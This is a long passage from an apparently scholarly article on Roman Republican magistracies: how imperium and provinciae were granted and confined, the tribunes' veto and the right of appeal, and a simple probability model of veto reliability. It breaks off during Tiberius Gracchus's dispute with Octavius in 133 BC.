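# Roman magistracies and the binding of power to office

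## The Roman Republic's offices, and what it means for a person to capture one

The Roman Republic governed the city of Rome, and eventually nearly the whole Mediterranean, from the expulsion of the last king, traditionally dated to 509 BC, to the rise of the first emperor, Augustus, in the 20s BC. It had no single head of government and very little bureaucracy. Each year the citizens elected officials called magistrates, and each magistrate acted on his own authority within his own field, such as judging lawsuits, looking after the treasury, putting bills to the voters or leading an army. The most powerful were the two consuls, who held much of the kings' former authority for one year.

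A consul on campaign commanded about 20,000 men and could have his own soldiers executed. Yet for most of the Republic's history, consuls gave up command when their terms ended, and the soldiers took orders from someone else. In the first century BC, a few commanders turned their armies on the state instead, and the Republic fell.

### The offices

Every magistrate had potestas, the lawful power that belonged to his office. Consuls, praetors and dictators also had imperium, the power to command, especially armies. The table lists the offices as they stood in the developed Republic. Its figures come mainly from essays by the historian Devereaux (2023) in *Collections* and from a survey of Roman institutions by the economist Matsusaka (2025), *The democratic institutions of the Roman Republic*.

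| Office and main work | Number | Term | Who chose them | Imperium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consul: led the main armies, proposed laws | 2 | 1 year | Centuriate assembly | Yes |
| Praetor: ran the courts, governed provinces | 1 at first, 6 from 197 BC, 8 from 81 BC | 1 year | Centuriate assembly | Yes, of a lower grade |
| Censor: counted citizens, kept the senate's roll, let public contracts | 2, every five years | 18 months | Centuriate assembly | No |
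| Aedile: streets, markets, public games | 4 | 1 year | Tribal assembly; plebeian council for two of them | No |
| Quaestor: public money | 2 at first, 8 by 227 BC, 20 from 81 BC | 1 year | Tribal assembly | No |
| Tribune of the plebs: protected citizens, vetoed public acts in Rome | 10 | 1 year | Plebeian council | No |
| Dictator: carried out one stated task | 1, only when needed | Until the task was done, six months at most | Usually a consul, by nomination | Yes |

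Most of these posts formed a ladder. A man served as quaestor, then perhaps as aedile or tribune, then as praetor and, if he was lucky, consul. For most of the second century BC, eight men a year became quaestor, six became praetor and two became consul, so most careers ended before the consulship. A magistrate who wanted the next office had to keep voters and his fellow aristocrats in mind while using the powers of his current one.

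### The senate, the assemblies and the unwritten rules

The senate was a council of about 300 men, nearly all of them former magistrates, who served for life unless the censors removed them for disgraceful conduct. It is not certain which office qualified a man for the senate before 81 BC. Devereaux calculates that eight quaestors a year, each with some thirty years left to live, would supply about 240 senators, while the higher offices alone would supply only about 150. Devereaux therefore concludes that either quaestors entered by right or the censors regularly chose former quaestors as senators.

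A magistrate summoned the senate and put a question to it. Senators gave their opinions in order of rank, former consuls first, while junior members moved to sit near the speaker they agreed with. At the end the magistrate could call a vote. The resulting decree was not legally binding. The senate could not legislate, try a case or appoint a magistrate, and if its decree conflicted with an assembly's law, the law prevailed.

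Magistrates almost always followed the senate's advice, even though it was not binding. The senate decided which war or province each commander received, how many troops he could raise and how much money the quaestors would release to him. Devereaux also points out a simpler pressure. After his year as consul, a man remained a senator for life, among the colleagues he had helped or insulted.

Formal power lay with the citizens, who met in four assemblies, one of which had become a formality. The centuriate assembly elected the senior magistrates and voted on war. The tribal assembly elected junior magistrates and passed laws. The plebeian council, which excluded the old patrician families, elected the tribunes and also passed laws. Citizens had to attend in person and voted in groups, with each group counting as one vote. They could accept or reject the presiding magistrate's proposals but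 not amend them. Matsusaka counts the Republic as a democracy because of these assemblies, though many earlier historians would have disagreed, since they saw it as an oligarchy that held elections. The legal position is less disputed. No court or second chamber could overrule an assembly, so the voters could lawfully make an exception to almost any rule about office.

None of this was written in a single document. Brennan (2014), in *Power and Process under the Republican “Constitution”*, suggests that the Romans never wrote one because the leading senators knew fixed texts would reduce their own influence, and because the system had grown too large for anyone to grasp as a whole by the time a legal literature appeared, around 200 BC. The Romans instead had particular statutes, accepted precedents and mos maiorum, "the custom of the ancestors". In a speech of 43 BC, the orator and former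 consul Cicero named all three as the sources of legitimate power and warned a general backed by two armed provinces that being able to do something did not make it permissible.

Many of the limits on Roman officeholders rested on custom rather than law. Custom set the expected age for each office and the interval before a man could hold the same office again, until a law of 180 BC began to write these rules down. By custom, tribunes also did not serve two years in a row. Romans took such rules very seriously, but an ambitious man could break one without repealing a law, and his success then gave the next man a precedent.

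### From 509 to 23 BC

The dates before about 300 BC are traditional, and some of them are doubtful.

- 509: The Romans expel their last king and put two yearly magistrates in his place.
- 494: The plebs, the citizens outside the patrician families, win officers of their own, the tribunes.
- 443: The first censors take office.
- 367: Plebeians gain access to the consulship, and the Romans create the praetorship.
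- 327: For the first time a commander keeps his authority after his year has ended.
- 287: Decisions of the plebeian council become binding on all citizens.
- 241: Sicily becomes Rome's first permanent overseas province.
- 146: Rome destroys Carthage, its old rival in North Africa.
- 133: A group of senators kills the tribune Tiberius Gracchus, who was seeking a second term.
- 88: The consul Sulla marches on Rome with his army. He retakes the city in 82 and rules as dictator.
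- 52: Pompey, consul for the third time, rewrites the rules for provincial commands.
- 49: Julius Caesar brings his army from Gaul into Italy and starts a civil war.
- 31: Caesar's adopted son Octavian defeats his last rival, Mark Antony, at Actium.
- 27: The senate gives Octavian the name Augustus.
- 23: Augustus receives, by vote, lasting powers of a kind that magistrates had held for a year.

### How good the evidence is

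The evidence for the first two centuries of the Republic is poor. The two fullest accounts are those of Livy, who lived from 59 BC to AD 17, and his Greek contemporary Dionysius of Halicarnassus. Both wrote more than 450 years after the kings had gone. At the start of the sixth book of *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912), Livy writes that the earlier period is obscure, that written records were few, and that nearly all of them burned when the Gauls took the city (about 390 BC).

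Livy and Dionysius also filled the gaps with the institutions of their own day. They call the first chief magistrates consuls, although the original title was praetor. Later writers dated the whole ladder of offices to 509, although it took shape over the following century and a half. Devereaux notes that Livy and Dionysius use the term for a proconsul, a man commanding in place of a consul, in stories set long before 327, though Rome probably had no proconsuls that early. The account in which every limit on power arrived in the Republic's first year is therefore more likely to be a later reconstruction than a memory.

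The evidence is better from about 200 BC. Polybius, a Greek politician who lived in Rome in the middle of the second century, described the system while it was running, though Brennan finds his sketch selective and too schematic. Inscriptions preserve the wording of some laws, including one from about 100 BC that set rules for commanders in the provinces. But Livy's continuous narrative breaks off in the 160s, and little more than an ancient summary survives of the later books. Lendering translates part of that summary in *Livy, Periochae 1-5*. For the Republic's last decades we have the speeches and private letters of Cicero, who held the offices himself.

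Cicero's dialogue *On the Laws* (translated 2014) also needs careful reading. It contains what looks like a code for the Roman magistracies, but Cicero announces that he will fit his laws to the form of state he approves of, and Michèle Ducos points out that he adds innovations of his own. The dialogue is good evidence for what a thoughtful senator believed an office ought to be, but other sources have to confirm anything it suggests about what magistrates did.

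### When a person has captured an office

Cicero's dialogue *On the Laws* expresses especially well the ideal that a magistrate only borrows his power. Cicero calls a magistrate "a speaking law". He writes that peoples who threw out their kings wanted "not to obey no one, but not always to obey one man", and that whoever commands should remember that he will soon have to obey.

To capture an office is to defeat that arrangement: the holder succeeds in keeping, widening or passing on the office's power against the rules that define it. Roman writers had plenty of words for such men but no agreed list of symptoms. The test used here is a modern one, made for comparing cases across the five centuries. An office is secure from its holder if:

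1. the power ends when the tenure ends;
2. subordinates transfer their obedience to the successor;
3. the holder cannot alone change the term, the scope or the succession;
4. someone outside the office can block or punish him.

The word "alone" in the third condition matters. Gaius Marius, a general whom the voters trusted during a run of military disasters, was consul in 107 BC and then in every year from 104 to 100. This repeatedly broke the usual interval between consulships, but the voters chose to break it, and repeated election is not by itself capture. The test also doesn't cover every kind of personal power. Marcus Aemilius Lepidus, censor in 179 BC, used that office to name himself first speaker in the senate. He was already head of the state priesthood, and he kept both positions until he died almost thirty years later. Brennan regards him as the closest forerunner of Augustus.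 But Lepidus gave up the censorship on time, and no rule forbade him to hold the other two positions.

An ordinary consul's year in the first half of the second century BC shows how the conditions worked. The centuriate assembly elected him, with one of the outgoing consuls presiding. On his first day he and his colleague met the senate, which settled their assignments. Such an assignment was called a provincia, a word that originally meant a job and later came to mean a territory. A consul who wanted a rich war in the East might be given a dull one in northern Italy. He could not conscript men without the senate's agreement, and the quaestors would not pay out money against its wishes.

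The third condition therefore held fairly well. A consul did not set the scope of his own command, and if the war outlasted his year in office, others decided whether to extend his command. He had some influence over the succession, because only a consul could hold the election of new consuls, but the voters chose the winners.

While a consul remained in the city, the fourth condition also held, and the check was immediate. His colleague or any of the ten tribunes could block his actions simply by objecting. In 138 BC, according to Matsusaka, the tribunes even imprisoned both consuls for drafting soldiers too harshly. When a consul crossed the pomerium, the sacred boundary of Rome, his attendants fixed axes into the bundles of rods they carried before him. From then on, no tribune had power over him, and his colleague was usually elsewhere with another army.

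When the year ended, a commander handed his troops to a successor or received an extension. Once back in Rome, he was one of 300 senators and no longer had immunity, so anyone could now prosecute him. The first two conditions were normally met without incident.

The end of a command was less clearly defined. A commander kept his full powers until he reached Rome, even after his replacement had arrived, so two men with imperium might be in the same region for some weeks. In 195 BC the praetor Marcus Helvius was leaving Farther Spain after two years there, and his successor lent him a legion as an escort. Although his command in the province was over, the soldiers followed him, and he reportedly fought a major battle with them and massacred the adults of a nearby town. The senate refused him a triumph, the great victory parade, because he had fought in another man's province, but it allowed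 him a lesser one.

In 171 BC the consul Gaius Cassius Longinus, whose provincia was Italy, marched his army out of it to attack Macedonia, a war assigned to someone else. He had tried to change the scope of his office by himself. The senate sent three envoys to catch him on the road. Brennan does not know what they told him, but Cassius stopped. He then stayed in the East as a junior officer until at least 168, and Brennan thinks this was surely to avoid punishment at home.

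That success for the fourth condition depended on the envoys finding an army on the move and on the consul fearing a body that had no soldiers of its own. Trials were an uncertain substitute. In the same year the senate censured a praetor for his treatment of two Greek towns that had surrendered to him, and a court later drove him into exile. According to Brennan, the senate had apparently never before interfered in this way with a commander's conduct inside his own province.

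## How military command was granted and confined

When the senate's envoys caught up with Cassius Longinus in 171 BC, he was lawfully consul and in command of his army, but he had taken it where he was not allowed to go. A Roman commander received his authority in steps. The voters elected him, a much older assembly confirmed him, the senate assigned him a war or a region, and he consulted the gods before he left the city. If he skipped a step, his enemies could argue that he was not a proper commander.

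### From the election to the city boundary

Election gave a new consul or praetor the potestas of his office. He would also hold imperium, which Devereaux, in *How to Roman Republic 101, Part IIIb*, describes as the power to use violence on the community's behalf, through the courts at home and through the army abroad. Greek cities usually divided a king's powers among separate officials for religion, justice and war, but the Romans assigned justice and war to the same officials. A consul had twelve lictors, attendants who carried bundles of rods, and a praetor had six.

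Command also had a religious side. Before any important public act, a magistrate took the auspices by asking Jupiter for approval and watching for signs, classically from birds. Only certain men could ask on the state's behalf. The augurs, the priests who ruled on these questions, sorted the auspices by grade and by place. Brennan explains that consuls, praetors and censors all had the highest grade, but that censors had it only for civil business and never held imperium. Inside the pomerium a magistrate was *domi*, "at home", and outside it he was *militiae*, "in the field", where he needed military auspices.

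Next came the curiate law, a vote of the curiate assembly that was a formality by the late Republic. Historians still disagree about what this vote did. Brennan thinks it validated a new commander's military auspices. The best evidence is that the censors, who had no military role, got their confirming vote from the centuriate assembly instead, which makes sense if the Romans reserved the curiate vote for men who would lead armies. Cicero, who was consul at the time, explained the censors' second vote differently, as a chance for the people to change their minds, but Brennan suspects that he was guessing. If a consul had to guess, the Romans had probably forgotten the reason.

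A commander's opponents could exploit the uncertainty, and tribunes in the late Republic sometimes vetoed his curiate law. In 54 BC the consul Appius Claudius might have had to go to his province without one. In a letter to the governor whom Appius expected to replace, Cicero reported Appius's argument that a consul ought to have the law but could manage without it, because the senate had given him a province and one of Sulla's statutes let him keep imperium until he re-entered the city. Cicero added that some people thought the governor could refuse to make way for a successor who lacked the law.

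A commander also needed a provincia. The senate listed the provinciae for the year, and the magistrates usually divided them by lot. Drogula (2011), in *The Lex Porcia and the Development of Legal Restraints on Roman Governors*, quotes the list for 184 BC. Both consuls received "the Ligurians", a people of north-western Italy, because Rome had no other war that year. Two praetors received the lawsuits in the city, one Sicily, one Sardinia together with an inquiry into poisonings, and two the Spanish commands.

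Influence could get around the drawing of lots. In 190 BC, according to Livy's *The History of Rome*, the senate told the consuls, Gaius Laelius and Lucius Scipio, to draw lots for Greece and Italy or settle the matter between themselves. Greece meant a war against King Antiochus, and Laelius, who had many friends in the senate, proposed that the senators choose. Lucius's brother Scipio Africanus, who had beaten Hannibal, offered to serve under him if he got Greece, and the senators then gave it to Lucius almost unanimously. The Romans had a term, *sors opportuna*, for a suspiciously lucky draw. Brennan doubts that chance had much to do with the draw in 137 BC that sent the young quaestor Tiberius Gracchus to the army in Nearer Spain, which was fighting a people with whom his father had once made peace.

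On the day he left, a commander took the auspices, made vows to Jupiter on the Capitol and put on a military cloak. His lictors also changed their dress, and they added their axes at the pomerium. Ancient writers describe this routine mainly when someone neglected it. In 217 BC Gaius Flaminius, who was on very bad terms with the senate, left secretly for his army before his consulship began, without performing the ceremony. Livy, in *The History of Rome, Book XXII*, reports the senators' complaint that Flaminius had no lawful command, because a magistrate had to bring his auspices from home and could not take them afresh on foreign soil. His soldiers still followed him, and Hannibal destroyed the army at Lake Trasimene.

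In 177 BC, two commanders in Histria, at the head of the Adriatic, backed by their soldiers, refused to obey the consul Gaius Claudius because he had not left Rome in the customary way. According to Livy's *The History of Rome, XLI*, Claudius was afraid of losing his war to the two men, so he left Rome at night, without vows and without lictors in military dress, and ordered them out of the province. They answered that they would obey him once he had set out properly. Claudius demanded chains for them, but the officer he asked refused, and the soldiers jeered. Claudius then went back to Rome, made his vows and was on the road again within about three days.

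The soldiers were hardly acting from piety alone, since Claudius had just insulted their commanders. But everyone involved knew which ceremony was missing, and even Claudius eventually performed it. A visible procedure gave an army hundreds of miles from the senate a fairly simple way to check whether a man who claimed command had been properly sent.

### Coming home

A magistrate who crossed back over the pomerium lost his military authority and had to renew it, while a promagistrate lost it for good. Cicero used this rule in 70 BC when prosecuting Gaius Verres, a former governor of Sicily. Cicero claimed that Verres had formally departed for his province and then kept returning to Rome at night to see a mistress. If so, Verres had lost his military auspices before he reached Sicily. Although the loss of authority was automatic in theory, somebody had to notice it and act on it, and nobody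 removed Verres during the three years he governed the island.

The Romans made one exception to the rule about the pomerium, for the triumph. If the senate voted for it and the people ratified the vote, a victorious general could keep his military authority inside the city for a single day while he paraded to the temple of Jupiter. Until the vote he had to wait outside, and in the late Republic some generals waited almost five years. Brennan notes that their imperium remained valid throughout, even when nobody had explicitly extended it.

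An inscription from Knidos, in what is now south-western Turkey, confirms that authority could outlast office. Hassall, Crawford and Reynolds (1974) published it in *Rome and the Eastern Provinces at the end of the Second Century* as a Greek translation of a Roman law from 101 or 100 BC. Under one clause, a commander who had resigned his magistracy could still investigate, punish, judge cases and appoint arbitrators until he returned to Rome, just as he could in office.

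Brennan calls this paradoxical. It was probably also convenient, since a former governor might have weeks of travel ahead of him. But ex-magistrates could abuse the respect that came with such powers. In about 110 BC Lucius Licinius Crassus, a junior official on his way home from Asia, stopped in Athens two days too late for the Eleusinian mysteries, a famous religious festival. He wanted the Athenians to hold them again, but they refused. Crassus's successor had already taken over in Asia, and Crassus himself had never held imperium.

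### One power or two

Historians disagree about what power a commander gained when he crossed the pomerium and lost when he returned. Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century scholar whose work on Roman public law shaped the subject, held that consuls inherited a single, indivisible imperium from the kings. He distinguished its civil form inside the pomerium, where citizens' rights restrained it, from its military form outside. On this view, a consul presiding over the senate and a consul besieging a town were using the same power under different restrictions. Devereaux's account of imperium as a complete package follows the same tradition.

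Drogula (2015), in *Commanders and Command in the Roman Republic and Early Empire*, rejects the idea of a civil form of imperium. Drogula argues that the potestas held by every magistrate was all he needed for his work in the city, and that imperium was for war. A man ordinarily used imperium inside Rome only in special circumstances, for example as a dictator, as a general celebrating a triumph, or after the senate had passed its emergency decree urging magistrates to protect the state. On this view, a consul who left the city across the pomerium began to use a different power, as well as facing fewer restrictions.

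Drogula goes further and argues that all commanders had the same imperium. In his view, a consul had more prestige than a praetor but no legal superiority in the field. If two commanders met, authority depended on whose provincia they were in, so the provincia was the main safeguard against conflict between them.

Vervaet (2014) emphasizes rank in *The High Command in the Roman Republic*, a study of the *summum imperium auspiciumque*, the highest command together with the auspices that prevailed over everyone else's. Vervaet argues that the senatorial aristocracy used this principle to reconcile shared office with the need for a single commander. Brennan mentions that when both consuls were in the field together, they held the auspices on alternate days. This fits Vervaet's argument, since the army had one commander each day while the consuls remained equals.

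Part of the disagreement comes from how far each historian trusts the ancient narratives. Vervaet is more willing to accept their accounts of the early centuries and finds constitutional principles that lasted. Drogula treats much of the same detail as later invention and sees the concepts changing as Rome grew. In *Spheres of Control* (2026), Drogula applies this approach to the origins of Roman government, trying to remove errors and anachronisms before reconstructing the history. There is too little evidence for the period before 367 BC to prove either side right.

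The evidence is better for the later Republic. A 2016 review of Drogula's 2015 book in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* praises the book's account of the provincia and finds it plausible that magistrates needed only potestas in the city, but it raises two good objections. The first is that praetors seem to have held less imperium than consuls. Gaius Sempronius Tuditanus, who was consul in 129 BC and wrote a work on the magistracies, already described the praetor's imperium as lesser, and the difference between six lictors and twelve looks more like a difference in power than in prestige. The second is that consuls ordinarily needed permission to leave their provinciae, which would be strange if a consul's provincia were simply a war, to be fought wherever the enemy went.

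Brennan gives examples of consuls overruling praetors in the Roman courts in 115, 77 and 67 BC. These seem to add to the evidence for ranked imperium but cannot settle the dispute, because Drogula can attribute anything that happened inside the city to the consul's greater potestas.

Rank and separate assignments were probably both in use by the second century BC, but separation seems to have been more dependable, because rank worked only if the junior commander accepted it. In 105 BC two Roman armies faced the Cimbri and Teutones, migrating northern peoples, near Arausio in southern Gaul. Quintus Servilius Caepio, a promagistrate, should have taken orders from the consul Gnaeus Mallius Maximus. He refused, according to Devereaux, because Mallius came from a family that had never sat in the senate. The enemy wiped out both armies.

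### What ran out at the end of the year

The dispute also affects how we understand the one-year limit. The Knidos clause and the generals waiting outside the walls suggest that a consul's imperium did not expire with his term, and that the calendar alone did not make him a private citizen again. The generals kept their authority until they crossed the pomerium. If that was the general rule, a commander whose year ended kept his imperium but lost his provincia, and with it his claim to a particular war, army and supply of money.

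Roman terminology does not fit this interpretation well. Brennan describes the Romans as extending the imperium itself when they first continued a man in command beyond his year, in 327 BC. But by the second century the practical result was much the same, because a general without a provincia had no war to fight and no army, even if he had imperium and lictors.

A commander's power therefore ended on time only while someone else controlled the assignments. For most of the second century BC that was the senate, which could name a successor, leave a commander in place, or decide that his task was finished. Drogula gives contrasting examples of that last decision. After the former consul Quintus Caecilius Metellus defeated the pirates of the Balearic islands, in a campaign begun in 123 BC, he went home and nobody replaced him. In 180 BC Quintus Fulvius Flaccus claimed to have completed his task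 in Nearer Spain by beating a Celtiberian army. The senate disagreed, because the territory would need a Roman commander however many battles he won.

The senate later began to lose control of the assignments. A law of 123 or 122 BC governed when the consuls' provinciae were named, and Drogula suggests that it required the senate to name them before the elections. The purpose would have been to stop consuls from lobbying for the commands they wanted. In Drogula's view, it also encouraged ambitious men to bypass the senate and ask an assembly for a command. An assembly could set any length and scope for an assignment, and if imperium had no expiry date of its own, nothing else would limit how long the command lasted.

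### Commanders who left their provinciae

For a long time Roman commanders could go beyond their assignments without much trouble, provided that they won. In 207 BC the consul Gaius Claudius Nero, who was assigned to fight Hannibal in southern Italy, learned that Hannibal's brother Hasdrubal had arrived in the north with a second army. Nero secretly left his own provincia and raced to join his colleague, and together they destroyed Hasdrubal's army. In 195 BC the consul Cato carried a major war in Nearer Spain over the border into Farther Spain, again without complaint from the senate. Drogula attributes this tolerance to the older meaning of provincia as the task of defeating an enemy, which allowed a commander to do whatever helped him win.

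Cassius's march in 171 BC was different because someone else already held the command in the war he was heading for. The senate learned of it almost by accident, when envoys from Aquileia, a new colony in the north-east, came to ask for help with their defences. The senators asked whether they wanted the consul Cassius to help, and the envoys replied that he had left for Macedonia. At first nobody believed them. The envoys could say only that Cassius's soldiers had taken thirty days' grain and that he had found guides who knew the way from Italy to Macedonia.

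The senators were furious that he had abandoned his own province and was trespassing on another man's. They also feared that by marching through unfamiliar tribes he would show those peoples a road into Italy. That day they sent the three envoys to warn him not to attack any nation without the senate's authority. These complaints support the reviewer's objection to Drogula. Fighting the wrong enemy was only part of the offence, because the senate plainly thought a consul was supposed to stay within a particular area.

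Within about seventy years, the Romans had put the rule into a statute. The Knidos inscription quotes from a Porcian law, the work of the praetor Marcus Porcius Cato. (Earlier laws of the same name dealt with citizens' right of appeal.) Cato's law barred a commander from knowingly leading an army out of his province, or travelling out of it himself, unless the senate had passed a decree, he was in transit, or he had reasons of state. He also had to keep his staff within the same limits. Drogula thinks the exception for reasons of state, though it sounds broad, was risky to rely on, because a commander on trial might have had to prove that his reasons were genuine.

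The date of the Porcian law is uncertain. The only praetor named Cato known from the right period held office by 121 BC, and Daubner (2007), in *Die lex Porcia, das Ehrendekret für Menippos von Kolophon*, connects the law with the 120s. Drogula prefers 100 BC or just before. Historians can securely name only 41 of the men who filled at least 132 praetorships between 121 and 100, so another Cato could easily be missing. The Knidos text dates the Porcian law to three days before the Feralia, a festival of the dead, but gives no year, as a drafter naturally would for a law passed in the current year.

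The later date allows Drogula to suggest a motive. Shortly before 100 BC two praetorian commanders, Marcus Antonius in the East and Titus Didius in Macedonia, fought beyond the usual limits of their provinces, apparently on their own initiative. Marius's repeated consulships had left fewer for everyone else, so an ex-praetor who hoped to become consul badly needed a victory. Both men won triumphs and then became consul. Drogula thinks the senate was happy to keep the territory but worried that other commanders would imitate them. This explanation is good but fragile, because historians dispute what Antonius's provincia was, no surviving source states that the senate disapproved of either campaign, and a date in the 120s would rule it out.

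Drogula also argues that the law mainly affected praetors, who usually governed territories with recognisable borders, whereas consuls pursued mobile enemies. The reviewer suggests that the law may instead have codified existing custom for all commanders. The senate's anger at Cassius makes that more likely, at least for the basic prohibition.

Whoever the target was, the Romans were now serious about enforcement. The law from Knidos set a fine of 200,000 sesterces and required magistrates to swear to uphold it. In 81 BC Sulla's treason law added that a governor must leave his province within thirty days of his successor's arrival. Enforcement still depended on a trial in Rome after the commander had come home, and Brennan finds that well-connected men were hard to convict. The rules also didn't limit how large a province the voters could give a commander, although they kept him inside it.

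## Colleagues, the tribunes' veto and the right of appeal

A Roman court could punish a commander only after he came home, but inside the city a magistrate could be stopped while he was still acting. His colleague could forbid the act, a tribune could veto it, and a citizen facing a flogging or execution could appeal to the people. Neither the colleague nor the tribune had to prove that the magistrate had broken a law.

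### Equal colleagues

Each of the two consuls held the full power of the office and could act alone unless the other objected. An objection blocked the act. This rule stopped only disputed acts, whereas requiring both consuls to approve everything would also have slowed down ordinary business.

Two equal consuls could give contradictory orders, so in Rome only one at a time took the initiative. He had the twelve lictors, who carried the bundles of rods called fasces, and the consuls normally took turns every month. Brennan explains that the other consul's imperium and auspices were dormant in the meantime, except for obstruction. A consul in the city therefore had little power of his own for half the year. Tradition attributed the arrangement to Publius Valerius Publicola, a consul in the Republic's first year, but it may well be later.

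Rank mattered too. A praetor could not interfere with a consul, and censors could block only each other.

In practice consuls hardly ever used this power. According to Brennan, men who held the same office almost never used their imperium against each other in the city. The most notable exception came in 95 BC, when the senate voted a triumph to the consul Lucius Licinius Crassus for fighting some undistinguished tribes in northern Italy, and his colleague Quintus Mucius Scaevola vetoed the decree. The two were not political enemies. Brennan suggests that Scaevola did not want Crassus to have the glory of a triumph during his year of office. Magistrates triumphed while in office only about a dozen times between 166 and 47 BC.

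Brennan also finds no secure case from the later Republic of a praetor in the city vetoing a current colleague. A litigant who disliked a praetor's decision went to a tribune, or sometimes to a consul. Praetors protected their colleagues much more readily than they restrained them. In 67 BC a consul smashed a praetor's official chair because the praetor had not risen for him, and the other praetors joined their colleague in judging only routine cases for the rest of the year.

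Vetoing a colleague insulted him in public and threatened the *concordia*, or harmony, that senators prized. He could also easily retaliate, since he had the same power over his rival until the end of the year. The possibility of a veto presumably deterred some consuls, but ancient writers would rarely have heard about plans that consuls quietly dropped. Most of the restraint that these writers record came from the tribunes and the senate.

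### The tribunes

A tribune had neither imperium nor lictors. His power rested on an oath. According to tradition, the plebs, burdened by debt, withdrew from Rome in 494 BC and came back only when they had officers of their own, whom they swore to protect. Any plebeian could kill a man who laid hands on a tribune and go unpunished. If a consul's lictors were dragging a debtor away, a tribune could stand in front of them, and they could not push him aside without risking their lives. The power to veto laws, elections and senate decrees probably grew out of this protection of individuals. Augustus later valued the tribunes' power enough to take it without becoming a tribune.

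The tribunes' inviolability apparently needed renewing from time to time. The podcast Partial Historians (2021) describes laws of 449 BC, named after the consuls Valerius and Horatius, that restored it and set harsh penalties for violating it. By then there were ten tribunes, and if one of them objected, the other nine could not outvote him. A senate decree that a tribune had vetoed survived as a *patrum auctoritas*, a statement of the senators' opinion, so people still knew what the senators had wanted.

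A tribune had to be present in person to use his veto, and his power ended about a mile outside the city. In 49 BC two tribunes who had vetoed measures against Julius Caesar fled to his camp, which was beyond that limit, so they could not use their veto there.

Brennan finds that inside Rome the threat of a veto was often enough to make even senior magistrates back down, especially if they suspected that the senate did not support them. Tribunes could also address complaints by passing laws. In 67 BC the tribune Gaius Cornelius carried a law that made praetors follow their own published edicts, which stopped them from changing the rules partway through the year to favor a friend or harm an enemy. Many senators disliked the bill but did not dare to say so openly.

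Few formal rules restrained the tribunes. In *De Lege Agraria*, a speech of 63 BC, Cicero attacks a land bill that would have given new commissioners their authority even if a tribune vetoed their curiate law. He mocks the bill's author, who was a tribune, for reducing the power of his own office. He also mentions tribunes' vetoes of the consuls' curiate laws without objecting to the power, and says that if someone uses it carelessly, "we form our own opinion".

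Romans also disagreed about whom the veto was supposed to help. In the third book of *On the Laws*, Cicero has his brother Quintus denounce the tribunate as a source of endless sedition. Cicero's character replies that a crowd with a leader behaves better than one without, because the leader knows that he is taking a personal risk. Russell (2015), in *The tribunate of the plebs as a magistracy of crisis*, argues that this defence is weak and that Cicero probably knew it. Quintus never concedes, and the third speaker, Atticus, agrees with him. In Russell's reading, the tribunes whom Cicero defends are sensible members of the elite who convert popular anger into disputes among themselves. This role is very different from protecting a debtor against the consul's lictors.

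### The right of appeal

Provocatio was a citizen's right to appeal to the people if a magistrate in Rome ordered him flogged or beheaded. The magistrate was then supposed to stop. The right originally ended about a mile outside the pomerium, so soldiers on campaign did not have it.

Roman tradition dated the right of appeal to a Valerian law of 509 BC, renewed in 449 and 300. Livy noticed that a Valerius carried the law each time, and supposed that it had to be renewed because a few powerful men kept threatening the plebs. But the earlier laws may have been invented. Roman writers liked to give each great family a consistent policy across the centuries, and a historian who knew about the law of 300 could easily have credited earlier Valerii with similar ones. Bauman, in *The Abrogation of Imperium*, dates the protection to about 300 and cites the scholar Heuss, who rejected both earlier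 laws.

The law of 300 BC forbade magistrates to scourge or behead anyone who had appealed, but it set no penalty and merely called a violation a "wicked act". Livy thought this had been enough for the men of that time, who had a sense of shame, but that hardly anyone in his own day would take such a threat seriously. The Romans evidently stopped relying on shame long before Livy was born, since the Porcian laws on appeal, passed in the second century BC, set severe penalties for anyone who killed or scourged a citizen. Brennan also credits these laws with extending the restriction to commanders in the field.

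The extension of the right of appeal beyond the city protected citizens only if it was enforced. In Rome, a citizen whose appeal a magistrate ignored could shout for a tribune of the plebs, who might arrive in time, but there was no tribune in a camp in Spain.

### How much protection did ten vetoes give?

Cicero's character in *On the Laws* also has a better argument for the tribunate. He asks what board of ten tribunes would be so mad that not one of them kept his senses. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when this confidence is justified.

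Suppose a magistrate proposes something outrageous and each of the ten tribunes has a 0.8 chance of staying silent. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.11. At least one tribune would therefore veto the proposal almost nine times out of ten.

If there is also a 0.3 chance that a common threat, such as an armed crowd in the Forum, silences all ten tribunes at once, the chance that nobody objects becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.107, or about 0.375. That is more than three times as high as before, although each tribune is still just as likely to object when there is no threat. A single patron who had helped all ten win election would have much the same effect.

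The rule that one tribune's veto is enough to block a proposal also stops good proposals. Suppose each tribune has a 0.05 chance of vetoing a sound bill because of a bribe, a grudge or an honest mistake. The chance that at least one of the ten will veto it is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.40. The table repeats these calculations for boards of two and twenty.

| Officers with a veto | Nobody blocks an outrageous act, independent decisions | Nobody blocks it, with a 0.3 chance of a common threat | Someone blocks a sound bill |
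|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

If all the tribunes face the same threat, doubling their number from ten to twenty would achieve very little. The chance that they all stay silent never falls below 0.3, however many there are, while the share of sound bills that at least one of them blocks keeps rising as more are added.

Real tribunes could do more damage than the model allows, since they could block the whole government as well as a bill. According to Roman tradition, two tribunes in the 370s BC vetoed the election of senior magistrates for years, until the patricians let plebeians become consuls. The length of that deadlock is hard to believe, but the deadlock of 133 BC is better documented.

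### The vote against Octavius

In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to limit how much public land one man could occupy and to distribute the rest to poor citizens. The main accounts are Plutarch's *Tiberius and Caius Gracchus* (translated 1921) and Appian's *Civil Wars* (translated 1899), both by Greeks writing more than two centuries later. In Appian's version, each landholder could keep 500 *iugera*, about 125 hectares, and another 250 *iugera* for each son.

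The landholders turned to another tribune, Marcus Octavius, a friend of Gracchus. Octavius vetoed the bill. He held a good deal of public land himself, and Plutarch reports that Gracchus offered to compensate him out of his own pocket, but Octavius refused.

Gracchus then used his own powers to forbid the other magistrates to do any public business until the citizens had voted on his bill. He sealed the temple of Saturn, which housed the treasury, so that the quaestors could not withdraw or deposit money, and he threatened to penalise any praetor who disobeyed. The magistrates were frightened and stopped work. No rule determined whether Gracchus or Octavius, who had blocked the bill, should give way.

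If Octavius held out until the end of the year, Gracchus would leave office with nothing. Mommsen, in a passage reproduced on the website Ellopos, observes that the government could put up with the inconvenience because the year would soon end. Two former consuls begged Gracchus, in tears, to take the dispute to the senate. He agreed, but the meeting achieved nothing, and Gracchus decided to remove his colleague.

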